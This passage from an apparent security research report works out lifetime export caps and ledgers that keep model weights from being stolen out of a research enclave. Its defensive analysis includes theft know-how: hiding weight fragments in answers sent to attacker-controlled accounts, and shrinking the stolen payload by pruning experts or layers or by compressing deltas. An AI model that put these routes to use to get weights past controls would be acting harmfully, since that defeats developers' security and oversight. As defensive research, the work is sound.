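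Greenblatt argued for capping even a mass public service. He started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb common in 2024 for training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers needed far more tokens from a developer's best model than it was trained on, he argued, the developer would do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expected a top model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer. He warned that the argument is weaker for cheaper models, which developers keep small so that they can serve many more people.

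His example was a future model that he called GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4 took up 1 terabyte when compressed and that each generation would be ten times larger, which gives 100 terabytes. For usage, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people:

8 × 10^9 people × 10^5 tokens = 8 × 10^14 tokens

At 0.1 bits per token, this comes to 8 × 10^13 bits, or 10 terabytes, so the safety margin would be 10. A second estimate, based on how much text OpenAI said it was generating in early 2024, gave 2 × 10^14 tokens.

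The usage forecast may have been about right. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month, four times Greenblatt's lifetime figure. But Google's total covers many models and appears to include input as well as output. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View of more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, and reports that output grew more slowly than the total between January 2025 and April 2026. Google does not say how much output its best model produces. If a tenth of Google's tokens were output, and a tenth of that output came from its best model, that model would produce 32 trillion tokens a month and reach Greenblatt's figure in about two years.

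Greenblatt's forecast of a 100-terabyte model looks much too high. A model that size would have 200 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Kimi K3, among the largest models with a published size, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Developers of leading closed models do not publish their sizes, so those models could be larger, but they would have to be about 70 times larger than Kimi K3 to match the forecast. Greenblatt noted that he had ignored improvements in algorithms, which could make the real model considerably smaller.

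The table applies current volumes to the reference model, which takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The first two rows assume that a tenth of the reported tokens are output, and the first also assumes that a tenth of that output comes from the best model. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Use | Tokens leaving per month | Exports per month at 1.4 bits per token | Exports per month at 0.1 bits per token | Time to export 500 GB at 1.4 bits per token |
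|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service on Google's scale | 32 trillion | 5.6 TB | 400 GB | 2.7 days |
| Internal coding tools on Google's scale (3 trillion tokens processed per day), with all output leaving | 9 trillion | 1.6 TB | 113 GB | 9.5 days |
| Restricted release to 10,000 customers, 1 million tokens each | 10 billion | 1.75 GB | 125 MB | 24 years |
| Research enclave with 20 projects, 10 million tokens each | 200 million | 35 MB | 2.5 MB | 1,200 years |

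A lifetime cap is not feasible for a mass public service if the model is anywhere near this size. Even at 0.1 bits per token, which nobody has achieved for ordinary answers, the service would export 500 gigabytes in 38 days. The question-asking protocol would not be enough either. At an average of 500 tokens per answer, 32 trillion tokens make 64 billion answers a month, and ten bits for each would come to 80 gigabytes. The margin would fall below 1 in just over six months. Volumes are also rising. The blogger O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, relays a figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's model APIs in October, up from 19 billion in May. Restricting uploads from a public service could still slow a thief down, but it would not rule out theft.

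Internal use fits under a cap only if most of the output stays within the boundary. A restricted release, at 1.75 gigabytes a month, is more manageable. After two years its margin would be about 12, leaving a little room for better compression of the weights. The research enclave would have exported 840 megabytes by then, for a margin of almost 600.

However, the enclave's margin does not protect copies of the same weights held elsewhere. Once a developer serves a model to the public, a thief can attack the servers that answer customers, where a lifetime cap is not practical. Lifetime caps therefore offer the most protection for models that are not yet released or are available to only a few customers.

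## Adding up exports across sessions, projects and people

A daily or personal limit does little to prevent theft unless somebody also adds up the exports. Suppose a developer lets each of 100 researchers export 1 gigabyte a year, or about 2.7 megabytes a day, which is too little for even the smallest AgentHarm log. Without anyone exceeding the limit, the group could export 125 gigabytes in 15 months, the size of the reference model at 1 bit per parameter. After two years the total would be 200 gigabytes, and the 266-gigabyte version at 2.13 bits per parameter would be only 1.3 times as large.

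This matters even if the researchers don't conspire. An intruder who controls the enclave's machines could alter the researchers' files without their knowledge, and an outsider could then collect many of those files from public repositories.

### Rate limits without a total

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) relies mainly on a rate limit. It calls for hardware that physically restricts the outbound flow from a weight enclave to a rate that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". It lists bandwidth accounting as an additional mechanism, with the physical limit as the hard cap if everything else fails.

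How much protection a slow line gives depends on the time scale and the assumed payload. A line that needs ten years to carry 500 gigabytes runs at about 1.6 kilobytes per second. The same line carries 125 gigabytes in two and a half years, and 72.5 gigabytes (the payload at 0.58 bits per parameter) in less than 18 months. If the model is worth stealing for two years, the line can carry 100 gigabytes before then, ten times as much as a 10-gigabyte cap allows. A slow line is also inconvenient for honest users, whose exports come in bursts. A team that needs 300 megabytes of logs would have to wait more than two days. By keeping a running total of exports, the developer could permit a faster line and still stop exports at 10 gigabytes.

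Cryptographers have faced the same problem. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, analyzed attacks that work out a secret key from the time or power a device uses. Blinding, the common countermeasure against timing attacks, slowed the leak, but the attacker still eventually learned the complete secret. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved tighter limits on how many bits such an attack can extract.

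### What the ledger records

An export ledger is a running record of everything that leaves the enclave. Each entry gives the number of bits, the time, the person and project that requested the export, whoever approved it, and the models it counts against. Equipment at the exit has to count the bits, because an intruder could falsify a count made inside.

If a file is compressed before it crosses the boundary, the ledger should count its compressed size. A developer could also send the file uncompressed and count the size a fixed lossless compression program would reduce it to. The counting argument still holds, because each compressed file unpacks into only one original. But the developer would then have to trust the program that measures the size, so sending the compressed file is simpler.

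Metadata also counts toward the total, including file names, timestamps, network headers and the marks that show where each file ends. If 100,000 files have names of 100 characters each, the names alone come to 10 megabytes.

When a transfer breaks off halfway, the ledger should count the half that got out, and then count the whole file when the researcher tries again. A refused request exports no file, but someone outside may learn of the refusal. If the only possible answers are yes and no, each answer carries at most one bit, so a million answers carry at most 125 kilobytes. A written explanation of the refusal counts the same as any other text.

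An export should count against every model whose weights an intruder could have reached from the machines that produced it. Suppose an enclave holds five models and a researcher exports 10 megabytes of test scores for one of them. Whatever its label, the file could contain 10 megabytes of weights from any of the five, so the developer has to count the full 10 megabytes against each model. Dividing the export among them, at 2 megabytes each, would understate the risk.

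### Ledgers for people, projects, institutions and models

A developer could keep export totals at several levels. The table shows what happens to each total when people cooperate, leave, renew their funding or share a login.

| Ledger kept per | Collusion | Staff turnover | Renewed grants | Shared accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Total grows with the number of people | Each replacement brings a new allowance | No effect, unless renewal restores personal allowances | Nobody knows whom to charge |
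| Project | Covers members of one project, but not several projects together | No effect | A renewed project may get a new allowance | No effect within one project |
| Institution | Covers one institution's staff, but not several institutions together | No effect, unless people move between institutions | No effect | No effect within one institution |
| Model | Total stays correct | Total stays correct | Total stays correct | Total stays correct, but does not identify the user |

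Even when each person has a lifetime allowance, turnover can increase the total that staff may export, because each replacement gets a new allowance. If 100 researchers may each export 2 gigabytes in total, and 30 leave and are replaced every year, 160 people will have had an allowance after two years, and together they could export 320 gigabytes. Only a cap on the total per model limits how much a thief can collect. The other totals help the developer divide the budget and notice unusual use.

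*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Attribution, an emerging web standard for measuring whether online ads lead to purchases. The browser gives each company that requests statistics its own privacy budget. *Big Bird* proves that one company can learn more than its budget permits even if no companies collude, and that the excess can grow in proportion to the number of other companies.

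One cause is that the companies' data affect each other. The advertisements a person sees may depend on statistics that other companies received earlier, so new data can reflect those results. The other cause is a shared budget on top of the separate ones. If many companies ask a follow-up question only when a first result is high, a high result makes the shared budget more likely to run out. A newcomer whose request fails can then infer that the result was probably high. Tholoniat and colleagues recommend one global budget for the privacy guarantee and keep the separate budgets only for practical purposes. The draft standard has adopted their design.

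In an enclave, a refusal reveals very little information compared with the size of the weights. However, one user can exhaust a shared budget and block everyone else. On the web, a malicious site can pose as many different domains and use up a visitor's budget in one visit. A developer knows who its researchers are, so invented identities are less of a risk, but one team could still open a dozen projects.

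Limiting how fast people can spend the budget is a poor remedy. Tholoniat and colleagues point out that it prevents sudden depletion but not gradual depletion, and that it hurts small advertisers with good reason to spend in bursts. Their system instead ties spending to the actions of real users, and they suggest letting each action open budgets for only two or three new domains. A developer could similarly tie each new project budget to something scarce, such as an approved research plan with named staff.

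### What differential privacy teaches about adding up

Statisticians who publish many results from one set of personal records face a similar accounting problem, because tables that are each harmless alone may together reveal a person's record. Differential privacy handles this by adding random noise to each answer, so that changing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1 percent when ε (epsilon) is 0.01. The privacy budget is the total ε that the data's owner will allow across all answers.

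Under basic composition, the costs simply add up. A thousand questions at 0.01 each cost 10, which permits a factor of about 22,000 and protects almost nobody. Advanced composition gives a lower total if the owner accepts a small chance, δ (delta), that the limit fails. For k questions with the same ε and no other chance of failure, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the formula as:

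total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With a δ of one in a million, the total ε for the thousand questions is 1.76, about a sixth of the sum of their individual ε values. The total is lower because the noise is random, so the losses from different answers partly cancel out.

This formula requires the owner to fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance, but analysts decide what to ask next after seeing earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this adaptive use. A privacy filter stops the analysis before the total privacy loss exceeds a fixed budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far.

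Adding up the privacy losses works for both tools. The advanced formula is not valid when analysts choose those losses as they go, but Rogers and colleagues found a filter that is only a constant factor worse than the formula. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) removed that constant factor. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that the problem can return with a more detailed measure of privacy, for which the obvious way to build a filter can fail when analysts adapt their choices to earlier results.

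An export ledger can serve as both a filter, which blocks exports that would exceed a set limit, and an odometer, which keeps a running total. Adding up export sizes is safe for both uses, even if a researcher chooses the size and content of each export after seeing the last one, because the counting argument applies to the total.

However, a ledger adds no noise, so it cannot use the lower total that advanced composition allows. An accomplice inside could put a different part of the weights in each file, so 100 files of 1 gigabyte each can carry a full 100 gigabytes of weights.

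Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one record, while a ledger limits how much information leaves about all the weights together. An exact answer to "Does this patient have cancer?" violates differential privacy but adds only one bit to a ledger. Conversely, a noisy table with a million entries can protect every patient and still take up several megabytes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that a short description is not sufficient for differential privacy. It also introduces approximate max-information, a measure that adds up over adaptive analyses and can be bounded by either differential privacy or a limit on description length. A developer can therefore borrow the rules for addition but cannot claim that a small export reveals nothing sensitive.

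### Repeated leaks about one secret

Quantitative information flow is closer to the export problem. It measures how much a program's visible behavior reveals about a secret, including over repeated runs on the same secret. In *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) study min-capacity, the most a run can reveal about a secret across all possible starting probabilities for that secret. If the runs are independent given the secret, their combined min-capacity is at most the sum of their individual min-capacities.

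Adding up the leakage from separate runs often overstates the total. In one example, a single run leaks 0.848 bits, and two runs together also leak 0.848 bits rather than 1.696, because the second does not improve the best guess at the secret. In another, ten runs leak about 0.13 bits about a secret with three possible values, while their min-capacities add up to 4.1 bits, more than the secret contains. A developer should not expect the total to be lower than the sum in an enclave, because an intruder who chooses what to export can avoid repetition.

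A developer might count each export only by how much it improves a thief's best guess, but the total could then be too low. Suppose a secret is A with a probability of 80 percent and B otherwise, and a clue points to the right answer 75 percent of the time. After one clue, A is still the best guess even if the clue points to B, so the clue doesn't improve the thief's chance of being right. With two independent clues, B becomes the better guess if both point to it. This raises the overall chance of guessing correctly from 80 to 86 percent, although each clue alone would have counted as zero. Kawamoto and colleagues need a correction term for cases like this, where some values of the secret are more likely than others.

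According to *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026), the leakage limits for separate sessions can be added to get a limit on the total leakage if each session's limit holds regardless of what earlier sessions revealed. Limits based on counting bits meet this condition because they hold regardless of what the recipient already knows.

### Resets and successive versions of a model

A developer should not reset the budget each year if it is still protecting the same weights. Recipients keep their old files, so a 10-gigabyte cap that resets annually is a rate limit. After five years, exports could reach 50 gigabytes, which lowers the margin at 4 bits per parameter from 50 to 10. Renewing a project's allowance is harmless only if the new allowance comes out of the same lifetime total. Allowances that expire also encourage people to export data they may never need. Returning unused allowances to a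 common pool, and giving the project first claim on them if it continues, would weaken that incentive.

Resetting the export cap for each new version of a model is riskier than it looks. If a developer saves a checkpoint every month and gives each one a separate 10-gigabyte cap, exports could total 120 gigabytes after a year. If training barely changed the weights in that time, most of the information exported about the first checkpoint also describes the twelfth, and the total is close to the 125 gigabytes that the model takes up at 1 bit per parameter. The developer should therefore keep one running total for all checkpoints from a training run and any models retrained from them. A model trained from scratch with new random starting values can have a new total. Exports from an enclave that holds both models would count toward both totals.

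A thief who already has an older version of the model needs only the changes. If an update changes a billion numbers stored at 16 bits each, the changes take up at most 2 gigabytes, so a ledger for the new version would be misleading if it compared exports with the model's full 500 gigabytes.

In the Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt suggests regularly reordering the model's neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged but keeps pieces of the weights copied at different times from fitting together directly. A thief would have to either restore a standard order each time, which may be hard to do unnoticed, or use substantially more bandwidth.

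Reordering the neurons is a useful obstacle to theft, but it doesn't justify resetting the export budget. If the reference model has 300,000 neurons in each of 100 layers, a complete description of one reordering takes about 63 megabytes. Weekly reordering would therefore add at most 3.3 gigabytes a year to what a thief has to export, and nothing if the thief can restore the order inside the environment.

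### Duplicate files and better compression

A recipient who already has a file learns almost nothing from a second copy. The safest way to avoid counting the file twice is to keep an archive outside the enclave and serve later requests from there, so the file doesn't have to leave again. If a program inside the enclave instead names one of a million earlier files, its choice carries about 20 bits, which the ledger should count. A file that is merely similar to an earlier one counts in full unless the developer sends only the differences.

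*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) addresses a similar kind of waste in a database that uses differential privacy. When analysts ask similar questions, answering each one separately uses up the privacy budget faster than necessary. The system instead creates one shared noisy answer and gives each analyst a copy with more noise added, so even if all the analysts collude, they learn no more than the shared answer contains. An outside archive has the same advantage. Twenty people who download the same 50-megabyte file have only 50 megabytes between them, whereas twenty separate exports would add a gigabyte to the ledger.

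Better compression of the weights is harder to deal with, because it lowers the margin without any new exports. Suppose a developer sets a lifetime cap of 26.6 gigabytes, a tenth of the 266 gigabytes the model occupies at 2.13 bits per parameter. After the developer has exported 25 gigabytes, someone shows that a model of this size still works at 0.58 bits per parameter. The payload falls to 72.5 gigabytes and the margin to 2.9. At 0.1 bits, the margin would be 0.5.

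The developer could limit such damage by releasing the budget gradually, for example at 5 gigabytes a year. If the 0.58-bit result appeared after two years, the developer would have exported at most 10 gigabytes and would still have a margin of 7.25. The ledger should store exports in bits, and the margin should be recalculated whenever the estimate of the payload changes. If the ledger records only that a project has used "40 percent of its allowance", that entry is useless once the cap has to change.

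### Who gets the budget

Under a lifetime cap, someone has to decide how to divide the allowed exports. If the developer approves requests in the order they arrive, the earliest teams may use up the cap and leave nothing for a safety problem that emerges later. Similarly, Zhang and He worry that an outside analyst with little authority could use up a database's privacy budget before the organization's own staff ask their questions. They give each analyst a privilege level from 1 to 10 and a budget proportional to that level.

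The same rule could weaken outside scrutiny of an AI developer. Suppose 15 internal teams have level 8, five outside teams have level 2, and they all share 10 gigabytes. Each internal team gets 615 megabytes and each outside team gets 154, which is less than the compressed logs of some individual GAIA runs. An outside evaluator could still publish its conclusions but might be unable to release the transcripts that would let others check them.

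An exported megabyte uses up the same amount of the margin whether an employee or an outside critic exports it, because the cap is set on the assumption that an intruder may control any machine in the enclave. A developer may know its employees better and trust them more, which is a reason to review outsiders' files more carefully but not to let employees export more. Outsiders also need exports more, because employees can return to data that stays inside.

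The developer also has a conflict of interest if it alone controls the ledger, since it could cite a shortage of budget to block embarrassing evidence. To reduce this risk, it could reserve part of the export budget for outside evaluators and let an independent party inspect the ledger and hear appeals. Written reports could have their own small reserve. A thousand reports of 10,000 words each take up about 60 megabytes, or 0.6 percent of a 10-gigabyte cap, so a shortage of budget would rarely be a good reason to withhold one.

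## Whether a useful part of the weights could leave within a research budget

The reference model has a wide safety margin after 1 gigabyte of exports and none after 1,000 gigabytes. Between those totals, the margin depends on how far a thief can compress the weights, whether part of the model would be enough, and what the thief already has.

| Total exports | Margin at 4 bits per parameter (500 GB) | Margin at 1 bit (125 GB) | Margin at 0.1 bits (12.5 GB) |
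|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 500 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 10 GB | 50 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 GB | 5 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |

Only the 4-bit column is based on compression tested on a model of about this size. Using the smallest tested version, which is 266 gigabytes, would reduce the margins in that column by nearly half. The margin after 100 gigabytes of exports, for example, would be 2.7. The 1-bit column is an extrapolation from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 0.1-bit column is an extrapolation from numerical error alone.

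A margin below 1 in the 4-bit column means a working model could have left, since 1,000 gigabytes can hold two complete copies.

### What half of the experts can do

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few experts to process each token. The experts hold nearly all of the model's weights. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, they hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters, according to *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). A thief could therefore take much less data by leaving some experts behind.

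Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, measured what a model can still do without some of its experts. Their method runs sample text through the model. For each expert, it multiplies the size of the expert's output by the weight the router gives that expert, then averages the result over the tokens that reach it. It then deletes the experts with the lowest averages, without retraining the model. The table shows scores, in percent, for a 4-bit version of Kimi-K2, an earlier trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI.

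| Test | Original | A quarter of the experts deleted | Half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Using tools | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

After half its experts were removed, Kimi-K2 wrote code about as well as before, but its score on multi-turn tool use fell by more than half. The small gains may be due to chance, because the researchers used only one random seed for the largest models.

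Coding performance depended on the sample text used to choose experts. For the large models, this text included programming exercises, tool calls and records of agents fixing software. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead, coding scores fell sharply, in some cases to zero. Someone who wants a single skill can therefore discard much of the model, as long as they keep the experts important for that skill.

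Leaving out the wrong experts ruins the copy. Deleting the half of Kimi-K2's experts that the router used least often cut the model's coding score to 5.6 percent and its SWE-bench score to zero. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more than 6,000, raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three others raised it only to 8.71. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

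Experts also work together, so deleting two of them can do more damage than the sum of deleting each alone. Tseng and colleagues include this in the cost of a deletion:

cost = sum over all pairs (i, j) of F_ij × p_i × p_j

Here p_i is 1 if expert i is deleted and 0 if it is kept. F_ii measures how much expert i contributes, and F_ij measures how much experts i and j contribute when the router picks both. In one model examined, the pair terms averaged 33 percent of the size of the individual terms. If two experts each have an individual term of 1 and a pair term of 0.33, the formula gives 1 for deleting one of them and 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.33 = 2.66 for deleting both.

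This method did better when the researchers deleted many experts. They used programming text to choose which 40 percent of the experts to delete from Qwen3.5-35B. The remaining model scored 62.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 64.3 for the original and 41.9 with the method of Lasby and colleagues. With half the experts deleted, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 48.0, and the score on the MMLU exam fell from 65.2 to 29.8, close to guessing. Answer formatting may account for some of these changes. For example, the original scored only 0.35 percent on a trivia test, while the copy with half the experts scored 10.2.

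Retraining repairs some of the damage. Tseng and colleagues took copies of Qwen3.5-122B that had lost experts to one of the two methods and trained them on 1 billion tokens of the original model's solutions to programming problems. The gap between the copies narrowed but did not close, so a worse choice of experts had lasting effects. A thief retraining this way would also have to export those solutions, which would add 175 megabytes at 1.4 bits per token, the rate Rinberg and colleagues reached for chatbot conversations.

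None of these copies would fit in a 10-gigabyte budget. Kimi-K2 has 1,026 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, including 8 of the 384 experts in each layer. These figures imply that about 11 billion parameters are used for every token, whichever experts the router chooses. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take up 5.4 gigabytes. The remaining 4.6 gigabytes would hold three experts per layer, fewer than the eight a token normally uses. At 1 bit per parameter, there would be room for 26 experts per layer, but the experiments kept at least half of the experts.

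A narrow task may need far fewer experts. Lasby and colleagues cite earlier work in which one group removed up to 80 percent of a model's experts without retraining, and another removed experts gradually during training until only one remained and preserved quality on specific tasks. A copy of Kimi-K2 with one routed expert per layer would take up about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which would fit under a 10-gigabyte cap. The pruning experiments predate Kimi-K2 and do not show that such a copy would outperform free models.

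### Missing layers

Whole layers are harder to do without, because each layer works on the output of the one before it. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the rest on answers written by the original model. The smaller model kept about 90 percent of the original's score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 percent on tests that required written answers.

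The researchers then made the repair easier. They retrained all the remaining weights on the original models' solutions to school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K set, and tested the copies on other problems from the same set.

| Model | Original score | After removing layers | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Mistral | 46.1 | not given | 11.3 |

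Some of the loss comes from damage to basic skills. Without certain layers near the middle, Llama failed at arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it had to produce only the first token of the answer. Without certain other layers, Qwen stopped closing brackets correctly in code. Performance at summarizing text declined much less.

Far more retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public version of Llama from which another team had removed half the layers before retraining it on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the original's score. They treat this result only as suggestive, because the other team used a different method and different data. They do not claim that recovery is impossible. Most of their own experiments used a single 80-gigabyte chip, and a state could afford much more computing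 power.

A thief might also combine stolen layers with a public model. Brown and colleagues scrambled one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and recovered a usable version within tens of training steps by fitting it into a smaller model from the same family. Relearning all the layers together was much harder. The experiment shows that a layer can be useful outside its original model, but not that a few layers from a frontier model would make a public model much more capable. If the reference model has 100 layers of equal size, 10 gigabytes would hold two of them at 4 bits per parameter.

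### When the secret model is close to a public one

The payload can be much smaller if the developer built its model by adapting a public one, because a thief then needs only the difference between each secret weight and the corresponding public weight.

*BitDelta* (2024) describes a way to store each difference in one bit. Suppose four weights changed by 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02. The method keeps the four signs and one shared size, 0.02, so the recipient rebuilds the changes as 0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. A real matrix has millions of weights but needs only one shared size. The method then adjusts that size to keep the model's outputs close to the original's. The paper reports minimal loss of performance. For a model with a trillion parameters, the signs alone would take up 125 gigabytes.

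Later methods compress the differences much further. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) presents UltraDelta, which rounds the differences to 4 bits, deletes most of them at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. The paper reports 80-fold compression for models with 7 billion parameters and 133-fold for models with 13 billion. Average scores on three tests, covering mathematics, programming and truthful answers, rose from 45.4 to 45.6 for the smaller models and from 50.9 to 52.1 for the larger ones.

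These ratios don't count the record of which differences were kept. Keeping 5 percent of the differences at 4 bits each takes 0.2 bits per parameter, 80 times less than the original 16 bits. A full record of which ones were kept would add about 0.29 bits per parameter. But the choice is random, so the recipient could recreate it from a short random seed, and a cautious developer should therefore use the 0.2-bit figure. For the reference model, 0.2 bits per parameter comes to 25 gigabytes, and the 133-fold rate comes to 15 gigabytes. After 10 gigabytes of exports, the margins are 2.5 and 1.5.

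UltraDelta's language-model results come from adapted versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, each evaluated on only one test. Training a public model much further, on many subjects, may produce changes that do not compress as well.

The difference can also be small from the start, because many developers freeze the original weights and train only an adapter. With LoRA, the most common method, the smallest possible adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at 16 bits each. If twenty projects split a 1.25-gigabyte cap equally, each would get 62.5 megabytes, and the adapter would use about a tenth of that.

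### Reasoning skill in 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller still. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each table of weights W as follows:

W' = W + U Σ (v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + ... + v_u P_u) V^T

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P tables contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the v values, which all the layers can share. A recipient who has the public model, the code and the random seed therefore needs only the v values.

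The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether each answer was right. With 13 trained numbers at 16 bits each, or 26 bytes, it scored about 91 percent on GSM8K. The gain was either 15 points or less than 4, depending on which starting score is correct. The score before training is 76 percent in the paper's text but 88.2 percent in its table of results, which lists 76.0 percent for a smaller model.

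Harder problems give better evidence. Training just 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and training 196 raised it to 53.2 percent. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 percent. The update of 196 numbers, which takes up 392 bytes, therefore gave 87 percent of the full improvement.

The researchers doubt that 13 numbers contain the ability to do mathematics. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Several results fit this explanation:

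- Training on written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.
- Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems before.
- Larger models needed smaller updates, perhaps because they already knew more.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and caution that the results may not carry over to other fields. For example, nobody has shown that a few hundred bytes could give a public model the ability to break into computer networks.

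Their paper also gives a reason why reinforcement learning may need only small updates. A reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. By the same arithmetic, a run with 1 billion attempts would supply at most 125 megabytes. Someone with the recorded rewards and the same starting model, problems, code and random numbers could in principle repeat the run, although this would take as much computing power as the original training.

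A small difference is often easy to reproduce. Anyone can train the 26-byte update on public problems, so stealing it would save very little work. Theft is worthwhile when the training relied on something scarce, such as secret data or a very large amount of computing power. A developer that used such resources to adapt a public model cannot rely on an export cap, because even a cap of a few megabytes might let the difference out.

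### How long a theft would take

Without a cap on the total, a thief can keep sending data until someone notices. Brown and colleagues model this for a public service whose servers an attacker has already broken into. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that the attacker controls. The time needed is:

days = compressed size / (daily output to those accounts × usable share)

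Their example model resembles GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume that each user receives ten pages of text a day (30 kilobytes), that the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and that a tenth of the output can carry stolen data. The attacker could then extract 600 megabytes a day. Extracting the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, or 188 if they were compressed 32-fold.

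If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the chance that a theft taking d days finishes undetected is (1 − p)^d. With p at 0.1 percent, compression raises that chance from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. The table shows how much the result depends on the other assumptions.

| Case | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, 16 bits per parameter | 6,000 | 0.25% |
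| Text only, 4 bits per parameter | 1,500 | 22% |
| Text only, 1.15 bits per parameter | 431 | 65% |
| Text only, 32-fold compression (0.5 bits per parameter) | 188 | 83% |
| 32-fold compression, 20,000 accounts | 1,875 | 15% |
| 32-fold compression, 1% daily chance of detection | 188 | 15% |
| 32-fold compression, each user also receives one image a day | 3.7 | 99.6% |

Several of these inputs are rough guesses. The number of accounts is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users. The usable share comes from research on hiding data in text, and Brown and colleagues apply it unchanged to images, where it could be higher. Developers could reduce the usable share with inference verification, which checks outputs against the model that supposedly produced them. The 32-fold compression is also slightly beyond what Brown and colleagues tested for capability.

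The fixed chance of detection is the weakest assumption. It makes a thief safer the faster the data leaves, although a sudden rise in traffic should be easier to notice, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out the computing work of compressing the weights on the compromised servers, which a developer might detect. Some of their other simplifications favor the defender instead, since they exclude insiders who carry out a storage device and assume that part of an AI model is worth far less than all of it.

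A research enclave sends out much less than a public service. If it exported 10 gigabytes a year, a thief who could use every bit would need more than 14 years to take out a copy of the reference model at 1.15 bits per parameter, or 15 months for a copy at 0.1 bits. A thief who could use only a tenth of the exports would need ten times as long. A lifetime cap of 10 gigabytes would stop either copy from leaving in full, even if the developer never detected the thief.

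### Where a cap alone is enough

The table applies the margins to four research programs that study the reference model. It assumes that the developer trained the model from scratch and that the thief has no earlier version.

| Research program | Total exports | Is the cap enough to prevent theft of the whole model? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty teams export scores, charts and probes, 50 MB each | 1 GB | Yes, with a margin of 12.5 even at 0.1 bits per parameter |
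| Twenty teams export logs of benchmark runs, 500 MB each | 10 GB | Probably, but the margin is only 1.25 if 0.1 bits per parameter is enough |
| Researchers publish ten sets of full agent logs, 10 GB each | 100 GB | No, because the margin is 2.7 with compression that researchers have already tested |
| Researchers publish feature dictionaries for every layer | 1.3 TB | No, because the exports are larger than the model at 4 bits per parameter |

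Better compression of exports could move a program up the table. At 1.4 bits per token, the ten sets of agent logs would shrink from 100 gigabytes to about 4.4. The margin would then be 28 against a 1-bit copy of the weights and 2.8 against a 0.1-bit copy.

Even the first program is vulnerable to an intruder who wants only a single skill. The intruder might train a model for that one task inside the enclave, and one gigabyte can hold a model with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

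## Enforcing the limit and logging every export

The limit has to hold even if an intruder controls every computer in the enclave. Enforcing it therefore requires equipment at the exit that those computers cannot alter, and a record of everything that passes through.

### Software quotas and physical limits

The cheapest way to limit exports is a software quota. The operating system adds up what each user sends and blocks further transfers once the total reaches a limit. This catches mistakes and stops intruders who have only an ordinary user's account. But an intruder with administrator rights can reset the total or switch the quota off.

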